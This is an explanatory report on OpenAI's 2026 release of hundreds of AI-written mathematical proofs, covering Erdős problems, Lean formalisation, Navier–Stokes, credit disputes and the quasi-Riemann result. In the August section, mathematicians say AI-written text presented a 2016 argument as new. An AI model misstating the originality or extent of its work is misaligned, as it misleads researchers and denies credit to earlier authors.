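# OpenAI's October 2026 release of 377 mathematical results and the Royal Society meeting that followed

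## What had happened between AI companies and mathematicians before October 2026?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, put 722 mathematical manuscripts online, all produced by an AI model that the public could not use. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that the company offered them as solutions to hundreds of open problems. On 29 October mathematicians met in London at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to discuss AI and their field, and press reports named the release as the reason. By then AI companies and mathematicians had been arguing for a year, at first about a list of mostly minor problems and later about one of the best-known questions in mathematics.

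### Problems, proofs and Lean

A proof is a chain of steps that covers every case, with each step following from earlier steps or from accepted starting points. Checking examples is not enough, however many one checks. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so someone might guess that it always does, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. A guess that has been put forward but not yet proved is a conjecture, and a single exception (a counterexample) disproves it. An open problem is a question that somebody has stated in print and nobody has yet answered. Confirming that nobody has answered it can be difficult, because the answer may be in a forgotten paper.

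The Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, goes every four years to mathematicians no older than 40. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Six were still unsolved at the start of September 2026, as Quanta Magazine noted in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

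Most of the results that caused trouble in 2026 came from internal models, which are AI models that a company uses but has not released. Outsiders can check a proof from such a model, but they cannot ask the model the same question to see how it answers.

Checking is slow work, since a long proof can hide a mistake anywhere. Lean is a programming language that hands the job to a computer. Someone (or some AI) rewrites both the statement and its proof in Lean, which is what mathematicians mean by formalisation, and the program then verifies every step. A complete theorem can take two lines:

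```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and states that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The second line is the proof. The word "rfl", short for reflexivity, means that the two sides are the same once the definitions are unfolded. Lean defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. The first rule turns the left side into n, so the proof is accepted. The same proof fails for 0 + n = n, because neither rule applies while n is unknown. That statement has to be proved by induction, by showing that it holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next. Mathematicians would not pause over the difference, but the same strictness lets Lean catch a gap on page 90 of a hundred-page argument.

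Lean verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind and whose ideas the proof uses.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a small cash prize. Quanta Magazine reports in *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023, mainly for personal use. By August 2025 the site held nearly 1,000 problems, each with a label such as "open" or "solved". The labels depended on Bloom's knowledge of a scattered literature, and some of the 111 problems that moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025 had been solved years earlier.

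In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, dropped the qualification and wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, who keeps the list of problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as eWeek reported in *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The model had found published papers that already solved the problems and that Bloom had not known about. Weil deleted the post, which other OpenAI researchers had echoed, according to The Decoder. Olson (2025) wrote in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. That is harsher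 than Bloom's correction warrants, because finding a paper he had missed is useful work, even though it isn't a proof.

Others made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with a friend, Liam Price, announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January the two had used GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a solution to problem 728, for which nobody could find a precedent. That month a team led by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported on a sweep of 700 problems labelled open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team found four new solutions and nine old ones that had been forgotten.

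The first result that mathematicians at large took seriously came on 20 May 2026. It concerned a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Choosing a different length in the grid as the unit can give more. In a grid of whole-number points, the distance √65 occurs often because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and a point well inside the grid has 16 others at exactly that distance. If the grid is shrunk so that √65 becomes 1, all of those pairs count. The best grids of this sort give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, C/log log n falls towards zero, although extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

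An internal OpenAI model disproved this. It showed that for infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that does not shrink as n grows (OpenAI 2026). Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The best known upper bound, from 1984, is of the order of n^(4/3), so the true answer is still far from settled. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems that have more of the symmetries that produce equal distances, and used known theorems of algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew these theorems well, but nobody had expected them to apply to points in a plane.

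OpenAI handled this announcement with some care. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper with a streamlined version. One of the nine was Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge and the Collège de France. He said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. Bloom asked whether anyone now understood discrete geometry better, and answered with "a moderated yes". Within weeks Bloom and three colleagues had used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

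### Ten results and a complaint about credit

In July Jacob Tsimerman, another of the companion paper's contributors, won a Fields Medal and announced the same day that he was moving from academia to OpenAI. On 1 August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An early internal version of Astra, its next major model, had produced all ten results. They included new limits on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space and a proof that a "non-sofic" group exists, which is an algebraic structure that simpler, finite ones cannot approximate in a certain way. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument in Lean.

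OpenAI wrote at first that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Specialists read the nearly 250 pages and disagreed. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American, for *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that the proof on packing balls depends on an argument from a 2016 paper Miller co-wrote, and that the AI-written text presents the argument as new. Miller called the pattern systematic and spoke of research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, traced the key step in the non-sofic result to ideas in two papers, from 2016 and 2019, but said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper. Fournier-Facio instead blamed the company's publicity, which was meant to sound as impressive as possible.

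The second diagnosis fits the facts about the non-sofic group better, and OpenAI reworded its announcement and promised small updates to the paper. But that diagnosis does not resolve Miller's complaint, which is about the mathematics as written. Neither man said the theorems were false. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

### Navier–Stokes

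On 8 September OpenAI announced the solution of a Millennium Prize problem, only the second of the seven that anyone had solved, as Scientific American pointed out. The Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the nineteenth century, apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, and the left side is the fluid's acceleration. The right side is the sum of the forces, which come from differences in pressure p, internal friction (viscosity, with strength ν) and any outside force f. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means the fluid can't be compressed. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup, or singularity.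 Real water can't move infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing it at a blowup.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and a proof of any one settles it. A and B say that with no outside force a smooth start always leads to a smooth flow, either in unbounded space (A) or in space that repeats like wallpaper (B). C and D say that for some smooth start and some smooth outside force the flow breaks down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves C and D. The fluid begins at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards, stretching and thinning as it speeds up, while the total energy stays finite. Keeping the force smooth is the hard part, because an infinite force could easily produce infinite speed. In OpenAI's construction, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous near the vortex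 but cancel so exactly that only a gentle force is left.

The proof left open what happens when no force acts on the fluid, which is how most experts had been writing the problem. Scientific American reported that they had assumed a blowup would occur with or without the force, and that the force term therefore hardly mattered.

OpenAI says it began training the internal model behind the proof on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones. They ran many copies of it as agents, which could write code, consult a stored version of the internet and message others in their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. About 100 agents first spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are Navier–Stokes without viscosity, and found a blowup with no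 outside force. The researchers then moved agents over from the other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed the most useful insights between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The finished Astra model, named GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to formalise and check the proof in Lean.

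So people chose the targets and steered the agents, which produced the mathematics. The scale was also very different from August's. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A customer would have paid $15 million for the same effort, company representatives told reporters, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

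Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had released a related result. They had found a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had devised the forcing method. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year extending it with the help of language models and reached the Euler result on 15 August.

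In a published account, Buckmaster says OpenAI told him on 6 September that its model had found a blowup for Navier–Stokes with forcing. He called the word "forced" "a bright red flag" because hardly anyone else was working that way. He had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and got no answer on whether the company had trained on them. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, twice pressed for Alpöge to be removed as an author, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

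Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It acknowledged the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and said it had offered to show them all its prompts.

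The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. OpenAI traces its effort to a rumour that it later connected with the pair, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote of their work that "we were curious if ours could do it too". They disagree over whether anything about the pair's method reached OpenAI with the rumour or through the drafts. The word "forced" is weaker evidence of this than Buckmaster took it to be, because versions C and D include a force and OpenAI says it gave them to some groups of agents from the start. OpenAI also says the proofs differ, and its Euler result has no force. But prompts can't show what a model was trained on, and on that point there is only OpenAI's word. Buckmaster, who wrote "I am not accusing anyone of anything", has asked for an independent investigation.

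Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that if a rumour is enough to set thousands of agents working on a problem, mathematicians have a reason to stop telling one another what they are working on. He was less concerned with who had seen what, and his worry stands even if OpenAI's denial is entirely true.

### The Fields medallists' letter

Three days later, on 11 September, a group of Fields medallists published an open letter, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The 25 initial signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it in 2026, and include Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Martin Hairer. They invited others to sign, and a week later the website Proofs and Prompts counted more than 7,000 signatories in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*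 (2026).

The signatories grant that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using those problems as benchmarks. They argue that famous problems serve mathematicians as landmarks. Solving one used to be a sure sign that someone had understood something new, and others would then spend years explaining and simplifying the idea until a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories say that companies collect the solutions but leave the work of understanding and explaining undone, and that a fast enough supply of "true/false" verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They add that hurried announcements leave no time to cite earlier work properly, a complaint that had also followed the August results. They expect other creative and scientific professions to face the same problem.

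The medallists wrote that AI could enhance real mathematical study and that the people in control of it would largely decide whether it did. They proposed no rules and did not ask anyone to stop. An earlier statement, the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, was more detailed. It grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands, and Leiden University (2026) reported that it took several months to agree. Tao regretted that the medallists had not had time to consult as widely.

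Not everyone was persuaded. Gowers did not sign and wrote a post explaining why. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied on Proofs and Prompts that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a landmark theorem of algebra, already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen suggested that it may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to make sense of what an AI produces. The unit distance result partly supports him, since people understood it and built on it within weeks. But that was one proof, and nine eminent mathematicians were available to explain it, while the medallists were worried about such proofs arriving faster than anyone can read them.

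On 21 September OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had "resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics". It said it was working with a new group of independent mathematicians, AGMAI, on how to release such results. It did not name the problems or give a date for publishing the solutions, and International Business Times reported that some mathematicians objected to a claim they could not check.

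## What did OpenAI publish on 6 October, and how were the results produced?

On 6 October, fifteen days after its claim of 21 September, OpenAI published the proofs behind it. There were far more than the "more than 100" it had mentioned. OpenAI put them in a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store files and anyone can see what has changed and when. They went online at 6 p.m. in New York, according to a Scientific American report that Slashdot quoted in *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is about a page long and includes no theorem names.

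### What the repository holds

Most of the release consists of 722 manuscripts laid out like research papers. They cover algebra, number theory, logic, topology and theoretical computer science, and many are more than 100 pages long (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026).

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 result families. Each family has a principal result and may also include companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In Family 102, for example, the main manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems stay hard for computers even when an approximate answer will do. Researchers had already shown that the conjecture would have many consequences. One concerns the vertex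 cover of a network, a set of points that touches every link. A simple method finds a cover at most twice as large as the smallest one, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee a fixed ratio below two, unless a great many other hard problems also have fast solutions. A second manuscript in the family proves this without using the conjecture, so the result would hold even if the main proof contained a mistake. Others do the same for related problems, so this one family contains at least four manuscripts.

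Each family contains 1.9 manuscripts on average, but the average varies by field. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in 40 families in theoretical computer science and 50 papers in 37 families in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

OpenAI also included Lean files for many of the proofs and said it would add more as it obtained them. For ten families, it included what its announcement calls "summaries" of the model's reasoning, in a folder named "reasoning_traces". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls the folder's name spurious. A trace would record the model's working as it happened, including dead ends, while these documents are much shorter accounts of its attempts.

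International Business Times reported that the manuscripts carry an open-source licence. Such licences generally let anyone copy, adapt and republish the material, so a mathematician can rewrite a proof they find unreadable and post the new version without asking permission.

OpenAI also set rules for revising and citing the papers. Corrections are posted as new versions and the old versions stay public, so later readers can look up the text that a citation refers to. The dates in the folder names help with this. The Unique Games manuscript is dated 23 September and the one on the Riemann zeta function 30 September. A manuscript on elliptic curves is dated 7 October, a day after the release, which suggests that OpenAI was already adding or replacing files. It had warned that some of the results without a Lean proof "could have issues" and had promised quick fixes. It also said that it was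 using GitHub for this release only and was looking at alternatives hosted by mathematicians.

### Why the counts differ

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within days, so the blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, gave the total as 719, still in 372 families.

Scientific American wrote that the 372 results either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them. By OpenAI's own account, as reported by Leech and colleagues, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That comes to about 234 full solutions and 100 special cases, with a little under 40 families left over. A special case can still be a major theorem. One manuscript proves the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about geometric shapes, for a single well-studied class of shapes, and specialists would have been glad of that alone. The conjecture itself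 remains open, so it should not be counted as a solved problem. Newspapers often reported all 372 families as solved problems, which is more than OpenAI claims. The Hindustan Times, for example, wrote that OpenAI's agents had solved "at least 372" problems.

The number 377 appears in a New York Times report by Kenneth Chang and Siobhan Roberts, which the Mexican newspaper Vanguardia published in Spanish as *OpenAI publica hallazgos sobre 377 problemas matemáticos y provoca pánico*. The article refers to "the 377 results" but doesn't explain what counts as a result or why the figure differs from OpenAI's. Vanguardia's headline refers to 377 problems instead. Other outlets then repeated the number. The Czech television channel ČT24, crediting the New York Times, reported 377 results in some seven hundred files in *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. The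 Czech weekly Respekt reported 377 new proofs in *OpenAI právě podnikla kobercový nálet na matematiku* ("OpenAI has just carpet-bombed mathematics").

The figure of 377 may come from an earlier count. The catalogue on Fortnow's website keeps OpenAI's numbering of the families. Its highest number is 376, and 123 and 163 are missing from otherwise unbroken runs. OpenAI therefore seems to have numbered a few more families than it ended up with, perhaps because it merged or dropped some late on, and an earlier total of 377 would fit. Chang and Roberts had also interviewed Tristan Buckmaster on the Monday night, apparently the eve of the release, so they knew about it in advance and may have been given the earlier total. This evidence is not conclusive, and the Times report doesn't include an explanation. The figure of 372 is safer because OpenAI says what it is counting.

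### How many of the results matter

Respekt also printed an estimate that about a third of the results are significant proofs of conjectures known to mathematicians in general, another third matter to a particular field, and the rest are lesser results or variants. The magazine gives no source for the estimate and doesn't say how the results were sorted, so it is best treated as a journalist's impression.

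Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems on a website called Proof Atlas. If each of the 90 belongs to a different family, they cover 24% of the families, which is not far from Respekt's first third. But AI models drew up the Proof Atlas ranking, so it is not quite the judgement of mathematicians either. Respekt's last third is odder, because OpenAI's families already group variants together. If the 377 "proofs" are roughly the same thing as families, there should not be many variants left among them. The description would fit the 722 manuscripts better.

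Leech and colleagues also counted 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the families. One network that breaks a claim about all networks is enough to refute it, and a machine might find one by searching cleverly through a huge number of candidates. Proving the claim requires an argument that covers every network, and most of the families are results of this more general kind.

The importance of the results will take longer to judge. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who signed the September letter and sits on AGMAI, told the Hindustan Times that a problem's importance eventually depends on what its proof makes possible elsewhere.

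### How the model produced them

The results came from an internal test. OpenAI used to measure its models on mathematics problems with known answers, such as those from the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. Once the models could solve nearly all of these, OpenAI could no longer use the scores to tell which model was better. Staff then built new tests from unsolved research problems and gave about 4,000 of these problems to the internal model.

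For most problems OpenAI followed one fixed procedure. It gave a single AI agent a single prompt, the written instruction that a model starts from, and left it to work. In one line of the prompt, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". OpenAI probably included this line because a model that recognises a famous open problem may reply that nobody knows the answer and summarise what people have tried, instead of attempting a solution. According to thezvi, the ten summaries also indicate that the model spent much of its effort checking its own arguments.

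International Business Times reported that the 722 manuscripts contain the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. OpenAI may have left out others that it considered correct but too slight.

OpenAI produced these results very differently from the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier, which used 10,000 agents. It says the average October result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of ChatGPT that works on a question for much longer than the ordinary one. The figure measures computing, not elapsed time, so the model may have spent more or less than three hours on a problem. Leech and colleagues convert it to between 1 and 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A million tokens is around 750,000 words of English. Their range is wide because the unit is imprecise, but even 20 million tokens is too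 few for thousands of agents to have worked on each problem.

OpenAI lists exceptions to its fixed procedure, including two of the most celebrated results in the release: the theorem on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, and the special case of the Hodge conjecture. Leech and colleagues infer that the zeta theorem needed far more than three hours of computing, which is plausible, although OpenAI gives no figure. Somebody also edited the 199-page zeta manuscript to make it easier to read. Most of the October results fit the description of one agent solving a problem from one prompt, but the zeta theorem, which drew the most attention, does not.

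The manuscripts also depend on one another, which complicates the simplest account of how they were produced. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying, whether it has a solution in fractions. The model's proof that no algorithm can is 62 pages long, and Leech and colleagues point out that it relies on two other new results from the same release. If the agent began with only the problem, it would have had to prove those two results on the way. Alternatively, OpenAI may have supplied them as established facts, or the agent may have been able to look up what earlier agents had proved. All three possibilities are compatible with "one prompt to one agent", but they would be quite different achievements.

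### Working the numbers

Most readers will take away a success rate of 9.3%, which is 372 divided by 4,000. Leech and colleagues call this rate "insanely impressive" but note that it is lower than the 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Without both lists of problems, nobody can tell whether the model did worse or the problems were harder.

The division also mixes units, because 372 is a number of families and 4,000 is a number of problems. The Unique Games family could have answered four or five of the problems on OpenAI's list, or just one, with the model adding the other results without being asked. The rate would be 18% if every manuscript answered a separate problem, and just under 6% if each family answered one problem and only full solutions counted. Including any correct results that OpenAI left out as insignificant would raise the rate. Results from outside the fixed procedure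 should be excluded.

The total amount of computing is just as uncertain. At an average of three hours each, 372 results come to about 1,100 hours. But by "result" OpenAI could mean a family or a manuscript, and its average may leave out all the failed attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate a cost of $100 to $1,000 per result. The table below multiplies that range and the three hours by each possible total.

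| What took three hours each | Number | Total hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result families | 372 | 1,116 | $37,000 to $372,000 |
| Manuscripts | 722 | 2,166 | $72,000 to $722,000 |
| All problems posed | 4,000 | 12,000 | $400,000 to $4 million |

The last row assumes that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. It could easily cost more, since a model that is making no progress may continue until it reaches a limit. The row implies about 32 hours of computing for each family published, more than ten times the figure in OpenAI's announcement. Its $4 million total is still well below the $15 million that company representatives said a customer would pay for the Navier–Stokes effort alone. These sums exclude the cost of training the model and of formalising the proofs in Lean.

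The average also doesn't show how much the time varied between problems. If the zeta theorem took 500 hours and OpenAI included it, the other 371 families would have averaged only about 1.7 hours each. If OpenAI left the exceptions out, it has published no figure for the most famous results in the release. Steve Dent reported for the technology site Engadget that the company withheld the computing figures for each problem, and those would have settled the matter.

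### What outsiders cannot work out

OpenAI has not said which of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve. The Hindustan Times remarked that such a list would make it easier to assess the technology's limits. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell, for example, whether the model is stronger in combinatorics than in geometry, because a field with few published results may have had few problems among the 4,000. Outsiders also can't tell how OpenAI picked the problems. Problems that staff thought looked approachable would make a much easier test than problems drawn at random from the research literature.

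The failures missing from the release matter most to someone who might want to use the model. When it could not solve a problem, it may have reported that it had no proof, or it may have produced a long, convincing argument with a mistake deep inside it. A mathematician could still use a tool that solves 9% of problems and gives up on the rest. But if it presents a proof every time and nine out of ten are wrong, somebody has to read them all. OpenAI must have had some way of separating the good proofs from the bad, but it hasn't explained how it did this for the results without a Lean proof.

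OpenAI's description covers the runs that worked, but it also leaves open how many others started from the same prompt. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a certain kind of problem on any one try. If ten agents each make a separate attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The successful agent would still have worked alone from a single prompt, so OpenAI's description would be accurate, but a user who tried the same model once would fail 99% of the time.

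Early reports said that OpenAI had not published its prompts. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had found prompts for ten of the proofs, the same ten that have reasoning summaries. OpenAI may have added them after the first reports, or the reporters may have thought ten out of 372 too few to mention. The prompts for more than 97% of the families are missing, and OpenAI presumably chose which ones to publish. A prompt can give the model a lot of help by mentioning a promising technique, naming a recent paper, or just asking for a counterexample, which implies that the conjecture is likely to be false. We can't tell from the ten public prompts whether OpenAI gave such help elsewhere.

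Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that nobody can test the claim about single prompts without access to the model, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Only OpenAI's employees can give the prompt to the model, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment, which they could do in most sciences.

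Sutherland's objection doesn't affect the validity of the theorems, because anyone with enough patience can check a proof, however many prompts and agents went into it. But readers have to take OpenAI's word for how cheaply and independently the model worked. Other mathematicians would use that account to judge what to expect when they get access to such a model, and it also has more commercial value to OpenAI than the proofs do.

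Outsiders can already run a weaker test by trying the same problems on models that are on sale. One user whom thezvi quotes says that agents built on public models from Anthropic and OpenAI had solved some of the problems before the release, and asks how many really needed the internal model. If few did, OpenAI's account of the rest becomes easier to believe, since a stronger model would need less help. But this test becomes less reliable over time, because the solutions are now on a public website and any model trained after 6 October may have them in its training data. Even if OpenAI released the internal model, a later version could reproduce the proofs from its training data, so an outsider would need the September version to repeat the experiment properly.

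### The model, and why OpenAI tests it in private

OpenAI has not named the model. The announcement calls it an "internal frontier model" and links those words to OpenAI's page on the Navier–Stokes proof, so the same model almost certainly produced both that proof and the October results. It is not GPT-6 Astra, the finished version of the model behind the August results. Axios reported in *AI is changing math* (2026) that OpenAI released Astra in the week of 8 September. The unnamed model is newer, since its training began only on 28 August.

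The model was probably still changing while it worked on the problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that the model solved its first hundred or so problems in less than a month of training. A model in training gets regular updates, so the version that worked on Navier–Stokes in the first days of September may have been noticeably weaker than the one that wrote manuscripts at the end of the month. The results may well have come from a series of versions, and OpenAI has not said which version solved which problems.

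A week before the release, AGMAI told AI companies that it did not support their testing private models on advanced mathematical problems. OpenAI defended the practice in its announcement, saying that it wants to give scientists the best tools it can and has to evaluate internal models on mathematics and other sciences to build those tools. Dan Roberts, who leads research at the company, told the New York Times much the same and described the proofs as a by-product of the tests.

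This is a reasonable justification for the testing, since a company that sells a research tool should know what the tool can do, and it can't learn that from problems its models have already mastered. It justifies the way OpenAI reported the results less well. If the purpose was to measure the model, the failures, presumably on thousands of problems, are as informative as the successes, but OpenAI published the mathematical results without most of the measurement data.

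OpenAI said on 6 October that it was "working to responsibly release" the model, but gave no date. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, published within weeks of the results, still called it an internal model. It is unclear whether the model has since gone on sale, because OpenAI never gave it a name that outsiders could match to a product.

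## What do the most important results say?

Specialists began working with some of the theorems in the October release within days. Four have attracted particular interest, concerning the primes, the colouring of the plane, the complexity of matrix multiplication and the limits of approximate answers. OpenAI supplied a Lean formalisation for each. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes these four families of results and 34 others. Xie's judgements of novelty are provisional because an AI read each family and searched the literature for earlier uses of its main ideas, and a later review corrected selected statements.

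### Zeros of the Riemann zeta function

For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler found that the same quantity equals the product of 1/(1 − 1/p^s) over all primes p. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which can be drawn as points on a sheet, with the real part as the distance across and the imaginary part as the height. The places where the function equals zero determine how the primes are spread out. Apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers, they all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero in this strip has real part exactly 1/2.

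A smooth formula, roughly x divided by its natural logarithm, estimates the number of primes up to x. Each zero adds a wave to the difference between this estimate and the true count. If the zero has real part β, the wave grows about as fast as x^β, so the zeros furthest to the right contribute the largest errors.

Before October, number theorists could exclude zeros only from a margin along the right-hand edge of the strip, and the margin became thinner with height, as Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* explains. A zero with real part 0.999999 could still have existed very high up, so nobody could prove an error of size x^β for any fixed β below 1. OpenAI's manuscript proves that no zero at any height has real part above 7/8. Zeros in the strip are symmetric about the line at 1/2, so none has real part below 1/8 either.

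There are about 5.5 × 10^77 primes up to x = 10^80. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the new theorem limits the error in the estimate of that count to x^(7/8), or 10^70, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to x^(1/2), or 10^40. The theorem therefore gives roughly the first seven digits of the count, and the hypothesis would give roughly the first 37.

Seven digits may look like a poor substitute, but for many purposes it only matters that the exponent is below 1. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH". (RH is the Riemann hypothesis, and quasi-RH is the usual name for a result with some fixed boundary below 1.)

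The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe the distribution of primes in patterns, such as the primes that end in 7. Its fixed boundary at 7/8 rules out a Siegel zero, which is a zero of one of these functions extremely close to 1. Number theorists had never managed to rule one out, and many of their theorems had to allow for the possibility.

Another consequence is Ivan Vinogradov's conjecture about the remainders left when squares are divided by a prime. For the prime 7, the remainders are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the smallest missing number is 3. Vinogradov conjectured that the smallest missing number for a prime p is less than any fixed positive power of p, even p^0.001, once p is large enough.

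Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, wrote that for a human this would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). According to Boursorama, he added that ruling out Siegel zeros presumably made it two medals.

The proof approaches the zeros of ζ indirectly, through the Möbius function μ(n). This function is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if n has an odd number. For example, μ(6) is +1, μ(30) is −1 and μ(12) is 0. The hard part is proving that, as n runs up to x, the +1s and −1s cancel well enough to rule out zeros far to the right.

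As Xie describes it, the model placed the sum to be bounded in a large family of similar sums, one for each value of a number u. The sum for u multiplies each μ(n) by a factor that depends on whether u is a sixth power modulo n. If u is itself a sixth power, the factor is almost always 1, so the sum is nearly identical to the original. Because the family contains many of these near-copies, a good bound on the average size of all its sums also bounds the original.

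The model bounded the average by using a chain of known identities to turn the sixth powers into squares, for which number theorists already had a sharp enough estimate. An important link in the chain is the cubic theta function, which Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson studied in the 1970s. Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had developed techniques for using it on a different problem. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and Xie found no earlier use of this theta function to bound sums of μ.

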